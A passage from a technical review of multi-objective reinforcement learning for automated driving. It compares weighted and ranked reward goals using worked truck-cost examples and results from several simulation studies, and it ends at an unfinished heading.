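If the operator tosses a coin before each trip to choose between the fast and slow policies, both costs average 5, which is better than the middle policy on both goals. With such mixtures available, every point on the front of average costs is optimal under some weights. But the weights still don't single out the coin toss, because with equal weights the fast policy, the slow policy and every mixture of the two tie at 5. A cap does single it out. If the average energy cost may not exceed 5, the coin toss has the lowest average time cost, which illustrates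 the point in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that constrained problems may need random actions.

The coin toss is an improvement if the operator cares only about average costs, as it may over a year of deliveries. But a customer who can tolerate a time cost of 6 but not 10 gets an unacceptable delivery half the time. If neither cost may exceed 7 on any trip, only the middle policy meets that limit.

The truck on the empty highway has no such gap. Its energy use rises ever more steeply as travel time falls, so each speed is the best choice for some pair of weights. Gaps are more likely where a vehicle has a few distinct options, such as overtaking or staying behind.

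### Raising the weights step by step

Since no single set of weights matches the ranking everywhere, Penlington and colleagues increase the weights while the planner is searching for a trajectory. For N rules numbered from 0, the most important, to N − 1, the planner minimises

f(x, λ) = λᴺ·r₀(x) + λᴺ⁻¹·r₁(x) + … + λ·r_{N−1}(x)

Here x is a sequence of control inputs and each r measures how badly x breaks a rule. The test rulebook's five rules cover, in order of priority, collisions, staying in lanes that run in the direction of travel, a speed limit of 50 km/h, lane centring and progress. If λ is 10, their weights run from 100,000 for collisions down to 10 for progress. The weighted sum ranks any two given options correctly once λ is large enough, but how large depends on the options, so λ has to keep growing.

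Penlington and colleagues offer two algorithms. One solves the whole problem for the current λ, then raises λ and solves again. The other raises λ after every small step of the solver, which requires much less computation but may give a less precise result. The older preemptive method takes the rules in ranked order and runs a separate optimisation for each.

They tested both algorithms in simulation. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, a car travelling at 50 km/h, too fast to stop, swerved into the opposite lane and then returned. At 18 km/h it stopped in its lane. In another test, the car had just overtaken and was still in the opposite lane. An earlier method for ranked rules kept it there because driving straight on broke one fewer rule than moving back. Both new algorithms returned it to its own lane because driving on the correct side ranks above lane centring.

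The guarantee is weaker than that of a full ranking. As λ grows, the solutions approach ones in which the most important broken rule is as far down the list as possible, but they may break that rule more than necessary. The theory also requires a rule's measure to have zero slope when the car obeys the rule and only then. This excludes a fixed penalty for any collision, because its slope is zero even when the car crashes.

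The measures have zero slope where a violation begins, like the squared speeding penalty, so small violations remain at any finite λ. If the truck's penalty per kilometre is 1 cent times the square of its excess speed in m/s, its cheapest speed is 80.9 km/h. Raising the weight to 10 or 100 cents lowers that speed to 80.1 or 80.01 km/h.

The policy-gradient algorithms of Skalse and colleagues also use changing weights. Each step improves a single weighted sum of the goals, but the weights change with the constraint multipliers and learning rates. In both methods, weights that change during optimisation can approach a ranking that no fixed weights represent.

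### How large weights drown small goals

Very unequal weights make the lower goals hard to learn, because errors in estimating the heavily weighted goal hide differences in the lower ones. Suppose the truck speeds for one second in one drive out of a hundred, and speeding has the safe weight of 601. Speeding alone then gives the score a standard deviation of about 60 points between drives. The algorithm needs about 14,300 drives to estimate the average score with a standard error equal to half a second of travel time. With a weight of 1, the standard deviation is only 0.1, and a single drive is enough.

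A weight of 1 is still eight times what the truck needs on an empty road. But in traffic, ten seconds of speeding might get it past a slow vehicle just before a long no-overtaking stretch and save a minute, which would require a weight above 6. A designer who doesn't know the most time the truck can save per second of speeding has to use the worst-case bound and accept the noise that comes with it. Skalse and Abate make the related point that approximating a ranking with weights takes some advance knowledge of the best achievable return on each goal.

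With many goals, the weights can grow so large that rounding becomes a problem. If each of five goals has 601 times the weight of the next, the top weight is about 130 billion times the lowest. In single precision, a common number format for neural networks, neighbouring values of that size are 8,192 apart. When a violation of the top goal is unavoidable, rounding can therefore erase differences of thousands of points on the lowest goal. Penlington and colleagues acknowledge that their growing weights may cause numerical instability.

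A ranked algorithm with a separate estimate for each goal avoids this rounding problem, but estimation errors still affect it. If its estimates of speeding are off by up to 0.05 seconds, two equally legal actions can appear to differ by 0.1 seconds. The tolerance has to be at least that large, or the algorithm will choose between them based on noise and ignore travel time. But with that tolerance, it also treats some real differences in speeding as ties.

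### Whether one reward is enough

These results bear on a wider debate about reinforcement learning. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. This reward is a single number, which they said could represent weighted combinations of goals as well as attitudes to risk. They preferred this general formulation to methods designed for several goals because they thought solutions to special cases usually don't generalise.

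Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is the special case, a list of rewards with only one entry. They point out that weighted sums miss some compromises on the Pareto front and that no single number can represent a lexicographic order. One of their examples is a self-driving car that has to limit travel time, energy use and expected harm to people, animals and property. They think a reasonable trade-off between these goals may well be non-linear.

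Missing some compromises matters much less if only averages count, because mixtures of policies then do at least as well. The objection that a single reward cannot reproduce a lexicographic order is correct for the order of all policies. But Silver and his co-authors can answer that some single reward makes almost any desired behaviour optimal, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* concedes that a single reward may suffice for a specific task in a known, fixed environment. Vamplew and colleagues reply that such a reward may exist without anyone being able to design it.

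On risk, Skalse and Abate contradict the original claim more directly. Suppose a designer prefers a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. The usual way to model such caution is to apply a curved function to the total return, so that each extra point counts for less. They prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no reward based only on the current state and action can reproduce this caution in general. A cautious choice may depend on how much reward the policy has already collected. The proof covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, but such a reward can exist in particular environments, such as one where each state can be reached by only one path.

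Vamplew and colleagues also give practical reasons to keep the scores separate. A policy trained on separate scores can adapt quickly when priorities change, and engineers can explain a bad decision by showing which goal the vehicle sacrificed for another. These advantages don't require a ranking, since a policy can learn from separate scores and still weight them when it acts, as in the truck study.

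## How driving shifts when fixed weights meet new conditions

A designer tunes fixed weights for one vehicle, one set of prices and one kind of traffic. When these change, the weights may no longer produce the driving the designer wanted. "Instability" is the usual word for this, but it covers three separate problems:

- Weight sensitivity: a small change in a weight changes the driving sharply.
- Shifting priorities: the weights stay the same, but under new conditions they strike a different balance between the goals.
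- Unstable training: the training algorithm never settles, or it settles on a policy that scores worse than others it could have found.

A designer can correct shifting priorities by recalculating the weights, but if the problem comes from the training, new weights may only hide it.

How much a small change in the weights affects driving depends on the options available. On the empty highway, the truck's cheapest speed is proportional to the cube root of the weight on driver cost, so raising that weight by 1 per cent raises the speed by only a third of a per cent. When there are only a few distinct options, the change can be abrupt. In the earlier example with fast, middle and slow policies, raising the time weight from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the best choice from slow to fast.

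### The truck when time costs twice as much

As noted earlier, doubling the driver's hourly cost raises the penalty needed to hold the truck at 80 km/h almost sixfold. For each kilometre and each extra m/s, that penalty equals the driver cost saved minus the drag cost added. In cents:

- with the driver at 50 euros an hour, 2.812 − 2.222 = 0.590
- with the driver at 100 euros an hour, 5.625 − 2.222 = 3.403

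Only the first number doubles. The threshold is a small difference between two larger amounts, so it rises by 48 per cent if driver cost rises by 10 per cent, and by 38 per cent if electricity becomes 10 per cent cheaper. It also depends on the truck's drag coefficient, which Pathare and colleagues set at 0.36 instead of 0.6 in their earlier study. With that lower drag and the driver at 50 euros an hour, the penalty would have to be about 1.45 cents, two and a half times as high.

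A safety margin helps less than one might expect. Suppose the designer sets the penalty at 1 cent per kilometre for each m/s of excess, 70 per cent above the original threshold. The table also shows a squared penalty that costs the same when the truck is 1 m/s too fast:

| Driver cost (€ per hour) | Linear penalty needed (cents) | Speed with linear penalty of 1 cent | Speed with squared penalty of 1 cent |
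|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | none | 73 km/h | 73 km/h |
| 50 | 0.59 | 80 km/h | 80.9 km/h |
| 60 | 1.15 | 81.4 km/h | 81.7 km/h |
| 70 | 1.72 | 86.2 km/h | 82.5 km/h |
| 100 | 3.40 | 90 km/h (top speed) | 84.8 km/h |

With the linear penalty, the truck drives at exactly 80 km/h for any driver cost between about 39.50 and 57.30 euros an hour. An engineer who tests the truck within this range sees no change in speed, even close to the upper end. Above that range the truck speeds up quickly, and from about 79 euros an hour it drives at top speed. With the squared penalty, the excess speed grows gradually, which gives the engineer some warning.

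A truck whose policy is already trained does not speed up when the wage changes, because the policy has no input for the wage. The failure appears when the operator retrains the policy with the new wage and the old penalty.

### Competing terms in eco-driving rewards

The same difficulty arises in eco-driving, which aims to save energy by driving smoothly. In *Learning Eco-Driving Strategies at Signalized Intersections*, Jayawardana and Wu (2022) trained a fleet of connected automated cars to save fuel at a simulated junction while losing as little time as possible. They write that the reward was hard to design because saving fuel competes with saving time, and because the two terms change at different rates, so the balance between them varies from place to place.

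Similarly, with the truck's weights unchanged, an extra m/s saves three times as much in driver cost as it adds in drag cost at 60 km/h, but only 1.3 times as much at 80 km/h.

Jayawardana and Wu tuned their reward by trial and error and ended up with eleven coefficients and a threshold for fuel use. When fuel use is above the threshold, the reward normally includes

−3·e^(1000·f) + 4·e^v

Here f is the average fuel use and v the average speed, both scaled between 0 and 1. Fuel can far outweigh speed, even though the coefficients 3 and 4 are similar. At the threshold, where f is 0.01, the fuel term is already about −66,000, while going from a standstill to full speed adds only 7 points. Below the threshold, the reward has no fuel term.

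If the printed coefficients are correct, this weighted sum works almost like a ranking in which keeping fuel use below the threshold comes first and speed matters only after that. The sum is also extremely sensitive to the 1,000. Raising it by a tenth would multiply the fuel term at the threshold by 2.7.

The finished policy handled one substantial change in traffic better than the formula suggests. When every car used the policy, fuel consumption fell by up to 18 per cent and average speed rose by 20 per cent compared with simulated human drivers. When only a quarter of the cars used it, a mix that did not occur in training, at least half of the fuel and emission savings remained.

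In *Eco-driving for Electric Connected Vehicles at Signalized Intersections*, Jiang, Zhang and Li (2022) left the reward with fewer goals to balance by using fixed rules for following other vehicles and changing lanes, which are meant to prevent collisions. The reward discourages frequent lane changes and abrupt acceleration, which would disturb other drivers. Jiang and colleagues report lower energy use without disruption to the human-driven vehicles. Both studies used only one traffic simulator, the open-source program SUMO.

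### Why a cost-minimising truck stood still

The earlier truck study, which also used SUMO, compared a simple reward with a realistic one. The simple reward, which the team describes as focused on safety, is

r = v/25 − penalties + 100/T on arrival

where v is the speed in m/s and T the duration of the trip in seconds. A collision, a near miss or leaving the road costs 10 points, and a lane change costs 1. With this reward the truck arrived in 97.8 per cent of drives, crashed or left the road in 1.6 per cent, and averaged 18.6 m/s. With realistic costs and revenue, it arrived in only 3.6 per cent. Pathare (2026), in *Efficient Tactical Decision Making for Trucks in Highway Traffic*, concludes that the cost-based reward is more demanding to compute with and less stable to learn from.

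The simple reward also rewards speed every second. A crash ends the drive, but its penalty only equals the reward for ten seconds at top speed. Under the realistic reward, the truck only incurs costs until it arrives, and one crash cancels the profit from more than 2,000 perfect trips.

Crash rates depend on how the truck's speed is controlled as well as on the weights. With the same simple reward, the truck crashed or left the road in 29.4 per cent of drives when the policy controlled speed changes directly instead of leaving them to a conventional controller.

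The cost-minimising truck got moving only when the team multiplied the revenue on arrival by 36. Multiplying it by ten didn't help. The truck averaged 1.6 m/s and arrived in 1 per cent of drives.

Discounting can explain much of this difference. The discount factor is 0.99 per one-second step, so revenue that arrives after 100 seconds counts for only 37 per cent of its value. The costs of driving come earlier, including about 1.34 euros of electricity to accelerate the 40-tonne truck from rest to 22 m/s. The table compares a drive at that speed with standing still for the full 500 seconds, which costs 1.38 euros after discounting. It assumes that crashes happen halfway, that a stationary truck never crashes, and that near misses are free:

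| Revenue multiplied by | Discounted gain from driving without a crash (€) | Crash rate at which the gain disappears | Drives completed in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.41 | none | 3.6% |
| 10 | 8.74 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 36 | 35.20 | 5.5% | 98.8% |

With the original revenue, standing still scores better even if the truck never crashes. With ten times the revenue, driving scores better only if the truck crashes in fewer than 1.4 per cent of drives, and even the truck trained with the simple reward did not achieve a rate that low. A half-trained truck crashes far more often, so it probably learned to stand still first. With 36 times the revenue, a crash rate of 5.5 per cent is low enough for driving to score better.

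According to this explanation, much of what looks like unstable training is sensitivity to the weights caused by discounting. Before discounting and excluding revenue, standing still costs 6.94 euros and driving steadily costs 2.32 euros.

Pathare and colleagues also introduced the goals one at a time. They did this with the original costs and with costs divided by the distance covered in each step. The figures are averages over five trained policies:

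| Goals in the reward | Arrived, original costs | Average speed | Arrived, divided costs | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and driver cost | 44.8% | 11.4 m/s | 57.5% | 12.3 m/s |
| The same plus energy cost | 10.4% | 3.8 m/s | 49.2% | 10.4 m/s |
| The same plus revenue on arrival | 7.2% | 3.0 m/s | 73.5% | 14.2 m/s |
| All goals from the start | 2.5% | 2.1 m/s | 73.3% | 14.4 m/s |

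The largest fall came when the team added the energy cost, and discounting explains this too. When only driver cost counts, a steady drive at 22 m/s costs 0.88 euros after discounting, less than the 1.38 euros for standing still. Adding energy, with the weight on driver cost unchanged, raises the cost of the drive to 1.47 euros even without the initial acceleration, so standing still becomes cheaper.

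Some of the trouble came from training, where the reward dropped noticeably at certain points whether or not the team introduced the goals in stages. Dividing the costs by distance made progress steadier, but the reward still dropped when the team added revenue.

Dividing by distance penalizes crawling, because a truck at 2 m/s incurs eleven times as much driver cost per step as one at 22 m/s. But it also shifts the priorities toward speed, because a faster truck both incurs less driver cost per step and takes fewer steps, so the reward counts the benefit of speed twice. Without discounting, the best speed for the truck in the worked example would rise from 87 to about 160 km/h, far beyond what it can reach. The change made the reward easier to learn from, but it would also create a much stronger incentive to break the speed limit.

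### A heavier safety weight and fewer successes

Lee and Kong (2025), in *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, changed the weights one at a time. Their simulated car starts to skid on a slippery road and has to regain its grip while avoiding up to two obstacles, 30 to 70 metres ahead. The reward in each time step is

r = 0.8·r_safe + 0.2·r_progress + 0.2·r_aux

The safety score r_safe depends on the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The auxiliary score r_aux is higher when the car drifts sideways less, accelerates gently, skids little and steers slowly. At the end of a drive, the car gains 50 points for success or loses 50 for colliding, spinning or leaving the road.

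With the original weights, the car succeeded in 81.8 per cent of 500 test drives. Lee and Kong then retrained it with each weight 50 per cent lower or higher and ran 100 test drives per setting:

| Weight changed | 50% lower | 50% higher |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 78% | 65% |
| Progress | 59% | 73% |
| Auxiliary | 38% | 66% |

A heavier weight on safety led to fewer successes. Lee and Kong suggest that the car became too cautious while recovering from the skid. The way the reward measures safety may have contributed, because the weight multiplies a score for keeping a distance while the penalty for a collision stays at 50 points. With 20 time steps per second, the heavier weight adds up to 8 points for every second the car spends well away from everything, which makes a collision matter less by comparison.

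The auxiliary weight had the largest effect, although its name suggests that it matters least. Halving it more than halved the success rate, probably because its score includes skidding, which the car has to stop.

All six changes made the results worse, which is less surprising given that there was almost no room for improvement. In 87 of the 91 failures with the original weights, obstacles blocked the car's path completely, so even a perfect policy would have succeeded in only about 83 per cent of drives.

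With 100 test drives, a success rate can shift by several points by chance. That may explain the 78 per cent result, but 65 and 38 per cent are too low to explain this way. However, two training runs with identical weights can also produce different policies, and Lee and Kong do not report repeating the training for these settings. All the weight tests used one simulator, CarMaker.

They also tested the original policy under new conditions without retraining it. With a car 20 per cent heavier, the policy succeeded in 74 per cent of drives. With 20 per cent less friction, the rate fell to 37 per cent, because the tyres could no longer produce enough sideways force even with full countersteering. Better weights would do little to overcome this physical limit, so a drop in performance on a new road does not by itself show that the weights have failed.

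### Letting an algorithm set the weights

If fixed weights are so hard to choose, the training algorithm could adjust them instead. The team behind *EvaDrive* first tried this with a planner that proposes several paths and scores each one separately on goals such as safety, comfort and progress. Training was free to change the weights that combine the scores. The results were poor, so the team went back to setting the weights by hand:

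| Weights | No collisions | Progress | Comfort | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 89.3 | 76.5 | 91.7 | 87.2 |
| Conservative | 99.1 | 87.2 | 100 | 93.5 |
| Balanced | 98.9 | 91.9 | 100 | 94.2 |
| Aggressive | 98.7 | 93.3 | 100 | 94.9 |

The team blames the drift mentioned earlier, away from safety and towards easier goals such as comfort and progress. Such a drift is likely because the weights that maximise the sum always put everything on the goal with the highest score. Suppose a path scores 0.6 on safety and 0.9 on comfort. Equal weights give a total of 0.75, and moving all the weight to comfort raises it to 0.9 without any change in the path.

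The measured scores only partly fit this explanation. If the planner had traded safety for comfort and progress, its comfort and progress scores should have stayed the same or improved, but they were also the lowest in the comparison. The team also reports mode collapse, meaning the planner proposes less varied paths. These results look more like a general breakdown of training than a simple trade of safety for comfort.

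The planner's driving was not very sensitive to the hand-set weights. The conservative setting gives safety four times the weight that the aggressive one does, but their collision scores differ by only 0.4 points, while their progress scores differ by 6. One likely reason is that the planner also learns to imitate expert drivers, and the weights do not affect that part of its training. These results come from one benchmark, with one figure for each setting. The paper's table and text are also inconsistent about which weights belong to comfort and progress.

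Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Training Wheels*, had more success with weights that change during training. They divide a robot's reward into two parts:

r = r_primary + w₁·r₁ + … + wₙ·rₙ

The primary reward is a fixed bonus for reaching the target. The auxiliary rewards, for things such as collisions, progress and stability, each have a weight between 0 and 1. A second learning algorithm, called the teacher, sets these weights based on the robot's recent results. The teacher's score is the robot's primary reward.

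The main difference from *EvaDrive* is that the teacher gains only if the new weights help the robot reach its target, and it cannot change the weight on that goal. In *EvaDrive*, changing the weights could raise the total even if the driving stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a robot in narrow corridors and on a small off-road vehicle. The table shows success rates in simulation:

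| Method | Corridors | Off-road |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights chosen by experts | 80.3% ± 2.0 | 34.4% ± 9.6 |
| Random changes of weight | 76.2% ± 2.7 | 12.2% ± 6.9 |
| Weights set by the teacher | 82.7% ± 2.0 | 76.7% ± 2.7 |
| Conventional planner | 71.0% ± 2.2 | 53.3% ± 2.0 |

Changing the weights at random worsened performance, so the gain came from how the teacher chose them. In the corridors, the gain over fixed weights was hardly larger than the spread of the results. The off-road gain was large, but fixed weights were a weak baseline there, since even the conventional planner did much better than they did. In a physical test, the robot succeeded in five out of five trials with the teacher and two out of five with fixed weights, but these are too few trials to support a firm conclusion. None of the tests involved road traffic.

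The method protects only the goals in the primary reward. In the off-road simulation, that reward did not include stability, and the vehicle pitched by an average of 6.1 degrees with the teacher, compared with 5.3 degrees with fixed weights. If the truck's primary reward were arrival alone and speeding were an auxiliary penalty, the teacher could increase the primary reward by lowering that penalty whenever speeding helped more trucks arrive before the time limit. To keep the truck at 80 km/h, the designer would have to include the speed limit in the primary reward, with a fixed penalty large enough to prevent speeding, or enforce it as a constraint.

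## What ranking gains in safety and costs in progress

Fixed weights can fail when conditions change, but that is a reason to rank goals only if a car can learn to follow the ranking. Two studies have trained cars with ranked goals and cars with weighted goals on the same simulated task. In both, the cars with ranked goals crashed less often. This safety gain need not reduce progress, because a car that crashes doesn't finish its trip.

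### An early comparison at a junction

Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a car in SUMO to cross a junction between a major and a minor road. They ranked four goals:

1. Valid lane changes: a hand-written rule removes changes into lanes that do not exist and changes inside the junction.
2. Safety: the car loses a point for a collision, or when the time to collision with any vehicle is below three seconds and still falling.
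3. Traffic rules: the car loses a point for failing to yield, up to a point for being in the wrong lane for its turn, and 0.02 points for failing to proceed when it has right of way.
4. Comfort and speed: a hand-written rule prefers accelerating up to the speed limit and avoids extreme actions.

The car considers each goal in turn and keeps the actions within a tolerance of the best, much as the value-based algorithm of Skalse and colleagues does. An older version, from 1998, accepted any action above a fixed threshold. Li and Czarnecki instead measured the tolerance from the best available action, because a neural network's predictions are often too inaccurate for a fixed threshold.

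They compared this car with one trained on a weighted sum of the same rewards. They also trained a ranked car that estimates the danger from each of up to 32 surrounding vehicles separately and uses the worst estimate. The table shows the results of 1,000 test drives:

| Method | Collisions | Failures to yield | Turns from the wrong lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
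| Ranked | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ranked, one estimate per vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Ranking the goals cut collisions by two thirds, and using separate estimates cut the remaining collisions by another two thirds. A weighted sum could also use separate estimates, so only the first reduction is evidence for ranking. Even that comparison favoured the ranked car, because hand-written rules covered two of its four goals while the weighted car had to learn everything from its reward.

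For a while during training, the car trained with weighted goals collided less often, but only because it stopped abruptly in the middle of the road and waited for traffic to clear. Li and Czarnecki tried other weights without significantly better results. They say good weights might exist but would be hard to find, since every new set requires retraining.

### Filtering actions from safety down to comfort

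*Beyond Scalar Rewards* reports a more detailed comparison in CARLA. Its algorithm, Pr-IQN, ranks five goals: safety (no collisions and no driving off the road), risk (keeping clear of other vehicles and obstacles), lane keeping, progress and comfort. The car uses a camera image and laser scans of its surroundings to choose a target speed and a sideways position in the lane, and a conventional planner calculates the path.

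Many algorithms predict only the average return of each action. Pr-IQN predicts the distribution of possible returns, separately for each goal, and describes it by quantiles. The 10 per cent quantile, for example, is the return that one drive in ten falls below. To compare actions on one goal, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Rescale the predicted returns to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that all goals use the same scale.
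2. At each quantile, find the best return that any action offers. Together, these returns form an ideal distribution.
3. Calculate how far each action falls short of the ideal on average.
4. Treat two actions as tied if their shortfalls differ by no more than a tolerance ε. Otherwise, the action with the smaller shortfall is better.

Suppose the car is approaching an intersection and the rescaled returns for risk are:

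| Action | 10% quantile | 50% quantile | 90% quantile | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Hold speed | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.23 |
| Accelerate | −2.6 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 1.27 |

With a tolerance of 0.4, braking and holding speed tie, so the choice between them depends on the lower-ranked goals. With a tolerance of 0.2, the policy chooses braking. It rejects accelerating in both cases.

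The algorithm compares actions on safety first and breaks ties by risk, then lane keeping, progress and comfort. If several actions are still tied, the car picks one at random. The ranking also affects training, because the predictions are based on later actions following it too.

As printed, the formulas for this comparison use only averages, although the paper presents it as using the whole distribution. No action beats the ideal, so an action's average shortfall is the ideal's average minus its own. The ideal's average cancels out when the algorithm subtracts one shortfall from another. In the example, the averages for braking and holding speed are 0.50 and 0.27, which differ by 0.23, just as the average shortfalls do. Unless the implementation differs from the formulas, the algorithm gives no extra weight to rare, very bad outcomes, and its advantage must come from the ranking, the tolerance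 and the training.

### Results in dense traffic

The team tested the car at three intersections without traffic lights that it had not seen in training. The weighted sum in the comparison takes its weights from a scheme by Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*. At full density, with as many vehicles and obstacles as the set-up allows, the results were:

| Method | Success | Collisions | Share of route completed |
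|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 43.4% | 53.8% | 56% |
| Weighted sum, larger network | 49.8% | 48.5% | 65% |
| Separate predictions, averaged across goals | 39.1% | 60.4% | 53% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.4 | 45.5% | 51.2% | 59% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.2 | 63.7% | 35.3% | 69% |
| Partly ranked, tolerance 0.2 | 64.2% | 34.3% | 70% |

With a tolerance of 0.2, the ranked car was safer than the weighted one and also got further, because fewer of its drives ended in a crash. The gap was smaller at half the traffic density, where the ranked car had a success rate of 81.6 per cent, compared with 73.7 per cent for the weighted car, and a collision rate of 17.5 per cent, compared with 24.8 per cent. The paper doesn't give average speeds or separate scores for comfort, so the ranked car may still have driven more slowly or less smoothly.

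Like Pr-IQN, the version that averages across goals makes a separate prediction for each goal, but it chooses the action with the highest average. It did worse than the plain weighted sum. The team attributes this to gains on lower-priority goals making up for violations of higher-priority ones. But an average gives comfort the same weight as safety, so this result is evidence against equal weights, not against well-chosen ones.

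Most of the gain depended on the tolerance. At 0.4, the ranked car barely beat the weighted sum and did worse than a weighted sum with a larger network. The team did not try values below 0.2, so the results do not show when a stricter ranking starts to do harm. The tolerance is also hard to interpret because it is measured in standard deviations rather than metres or km/h.

The team also trained a car without the ranking and applied it only when the car chose its actions. At full density and a tolerance of 0.2, this car collided slightly less often, in 33.5 per cent of drives, but succeeded in only 61.2 per cent. In about 4 per cent of drives it neither succeeded, collided nor left the road, presumably because time ran out. This share was 0.3 per cent for the car that was also trained with the ranking. Training with the ranking may therefore make the car less hesitant, although the differences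 are close to the spread between runs.

The partly ranked version keeps safety at the top but does not rank risk and lane keeping against each other. It did about as well as the full ranking at full density and slightly worse in lighter traffic. When the team left the ranking out of training, the partly ranked version's success rate at full density fell to 50.3 per cent. Designers may therefore not need to settle every priority, as long as they train the car with the ones they have settled.

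The evidence for the ranking's advantage is moderate. The team trained each method only three times, and the weighted sum's success rate had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across the test results. If most of this variation lies between training runs, the ranking's 20-point lead is about two standard errors. Even the best car crashed in about a third of its drives at full density. The tests did not measure energy use or compliance with speed limits, so they are weak evidence of how a ranking would affect a truck on an open highway.

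### Turning the hierarchy back into weights

The scheme that supplied the baseline's weights starts from a hierarchy too. Abouelazm and colleagues arrange the goals in levels and calculate the weight of level i as

wᵢ = βⁱ⁻¹, with β = 0.25

Progress and risk share the first level and have a weight of 1. Driving style, which means staying near a target speed and the centre of the lane, has a weight of 0.25, and comfort has a weight of 0.0625. Above these levels, the penalty for breaking a traffic rule is one point per time step. The penalty for a collision is 25 to 50 points, depending on the car's speed, and the penalty for leaving the road is 50.

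Rulebooks often put progress at the bottom, but Abouelazm and colleagues put it near the top because a car trained with very little weight on progress might learn never to move.

The weights are too close together for the sum to preserve the order of the hierarchy. A stationary car loses 0.125 points per time step for missing its target speed, so waiting for eight steps loses as many points as breaking a traffic rule for one. If a red light lasted long enough, running it could score better than waiting. The tests could not show this because none of the intersections had traffic lights.

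The team trained cars with more and more of the reward's terms. At full density, the results were:

| Terms in the reward | Success | Collisions | Left the road | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic rules and progress | 21.2% | 61.9% | 16.7% | 2.42 m/s |
| The same plus driving style and comfort | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% | 2.91 m/s |
| The same plus risk | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% | 2.78 m/s |

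The risk term penalises the car for coming too close to other vehicles and obstacles, given their stopping distances. It cut collisions by 24 percentage points and hardly slowed the car, but the car left the road much more often. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off. The reward penalises leaving the road at least as heavily as a collision, so it does not favour leaving the road. The car probably moved sideways to escape the risk penalty, which does not cover the edge of the road, and went too far.

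All three cars used a weighted sum, so the experiment shows the value of a risk term, not of a hierarchy. It also casts some doubt on the baseline in the later *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. The best weighted car here collided in 38.8 per cent of drives at full density, compared with 35.3 per cent for that paper's ranked car and 53.8 per cent for its baseline. The studies used different learning algorithms and slightly different goals, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a weighted sum can avoid collisions better than that baseline did.

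The weighting formula follows a method from *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues, 2024). A strict ranking can leave a car waiting behind a parked vehicle, as in the test by Xiao and colleagues. Bogdoll and colleagues wanted a car that breaks a rule only when it has to, so they combined a ranked rulebook with a reward that depends on the situation. This lets the car learn when an exception is allowed.

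They report that the car learned faster than a baseline without these additions and usually handled the exceptions successfully. But the car received perfect information about its situation, whereas a real car would have to recognise a justified exception by itself. As *Beyond Scalar Rewards* points out, the method also combines the ranked scores into a single number for training, so it does not test whether a strict ranking would work better.

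### When a tiny gain in safety stops the car

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* itself warns that a car applying a ranking too strictly might give up a lot of progress for a negligible gain in clearance, and end up standing still. Suppose the truck is following another vehicle at 80 km/h, and its designer ranks the gap between them above travel time. If the truck slows by 1 km/h, the gap grows by about 17 metres in a minute. Under this ranking, slowing down is better even if the gap is already 500 metres, and slowing down further is better still, so the truck falls back until it stops.

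As with ranking energy above travel time, a threshold or slack prevents this, but learning algorithms that use either can fail in other ways.

### How slack can keep a vehicle from arriving

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate one such failure with a small maze. A single square between the start and the goal carries a penalty. The direct route through it takes two moves, and the detour around it takes four. Reaching the goal ranks first and avoiding the penalty ranks second. The designer will accept a slightly later arrival, so the agent should take the detour.

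Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points and the discount factor is 0.98 per move. The problem then arises as follows:

1. At the start, the direct route is worth 98 points on the first goal, because the reward comes one move after the present one. The detour is worth 94.1.
2. The slack must therefore be at least 3.9 points, or the algorithm will reject the detour.
3. At the end of the detour, the agent stands next to the goal. Moving to the goal is worth 100 points. Bumping into the wall and staying put is worth 98, because the agent could still reach the goal on its next move.
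4. The difference is only 2 points, so a slack of 3.9 allows both actions. Neither incurs a penalty, so the second goal does not decide between them.
5. The agent may therefore bump into the wall. It then faces the same choice with the same slack, and may do this for ever.

The slack would have to be less than 2 points to ensure that the agent takes the last step. No single value meets both requirements. Tercan and Prabhu show that this is true for any discount factor above about 0.62, and most designers use values close to 1. The theoretical limit on losses from slack is also too loose to help, because a slack of 3.9 points per decision allows a total loss of 194 points, more than the agent can earn by arriving.

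Discounting also makes it impossible to allow only the worthwhile detours. In a longer maze, Tercan and Prabhu place a severe penalty near the start, two milder ones in the middle and another severe one near the goal. Avoiding any of them takes two extra moves. A sensible agent might avoid only the severe ones, but a detour near the goal reduces the discounted reward more than an earlier one, so any slack that allows the last detour allows all of them.

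These mazes rank arrival above safety, the reverse of the usual order in driving. In Li and Czarnecki's ranking, the lowest goal also favours acceleration, which keeps the car moving, and Tercan and Prabhu list that study among the successes. Vamplew and others demonstrated a failure in 2011 that is more relevant to speed limits. It arises when the vehicle collects its score on a higher goal along the way, because thresholded algorithms use only future scores. Suppose a designer allows a truck ten seconds of speeding per trip. After the truck has used all ten, the algorithm can still allow another ten, because it does not count the seconds already used.

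### Protecting higher goals during training

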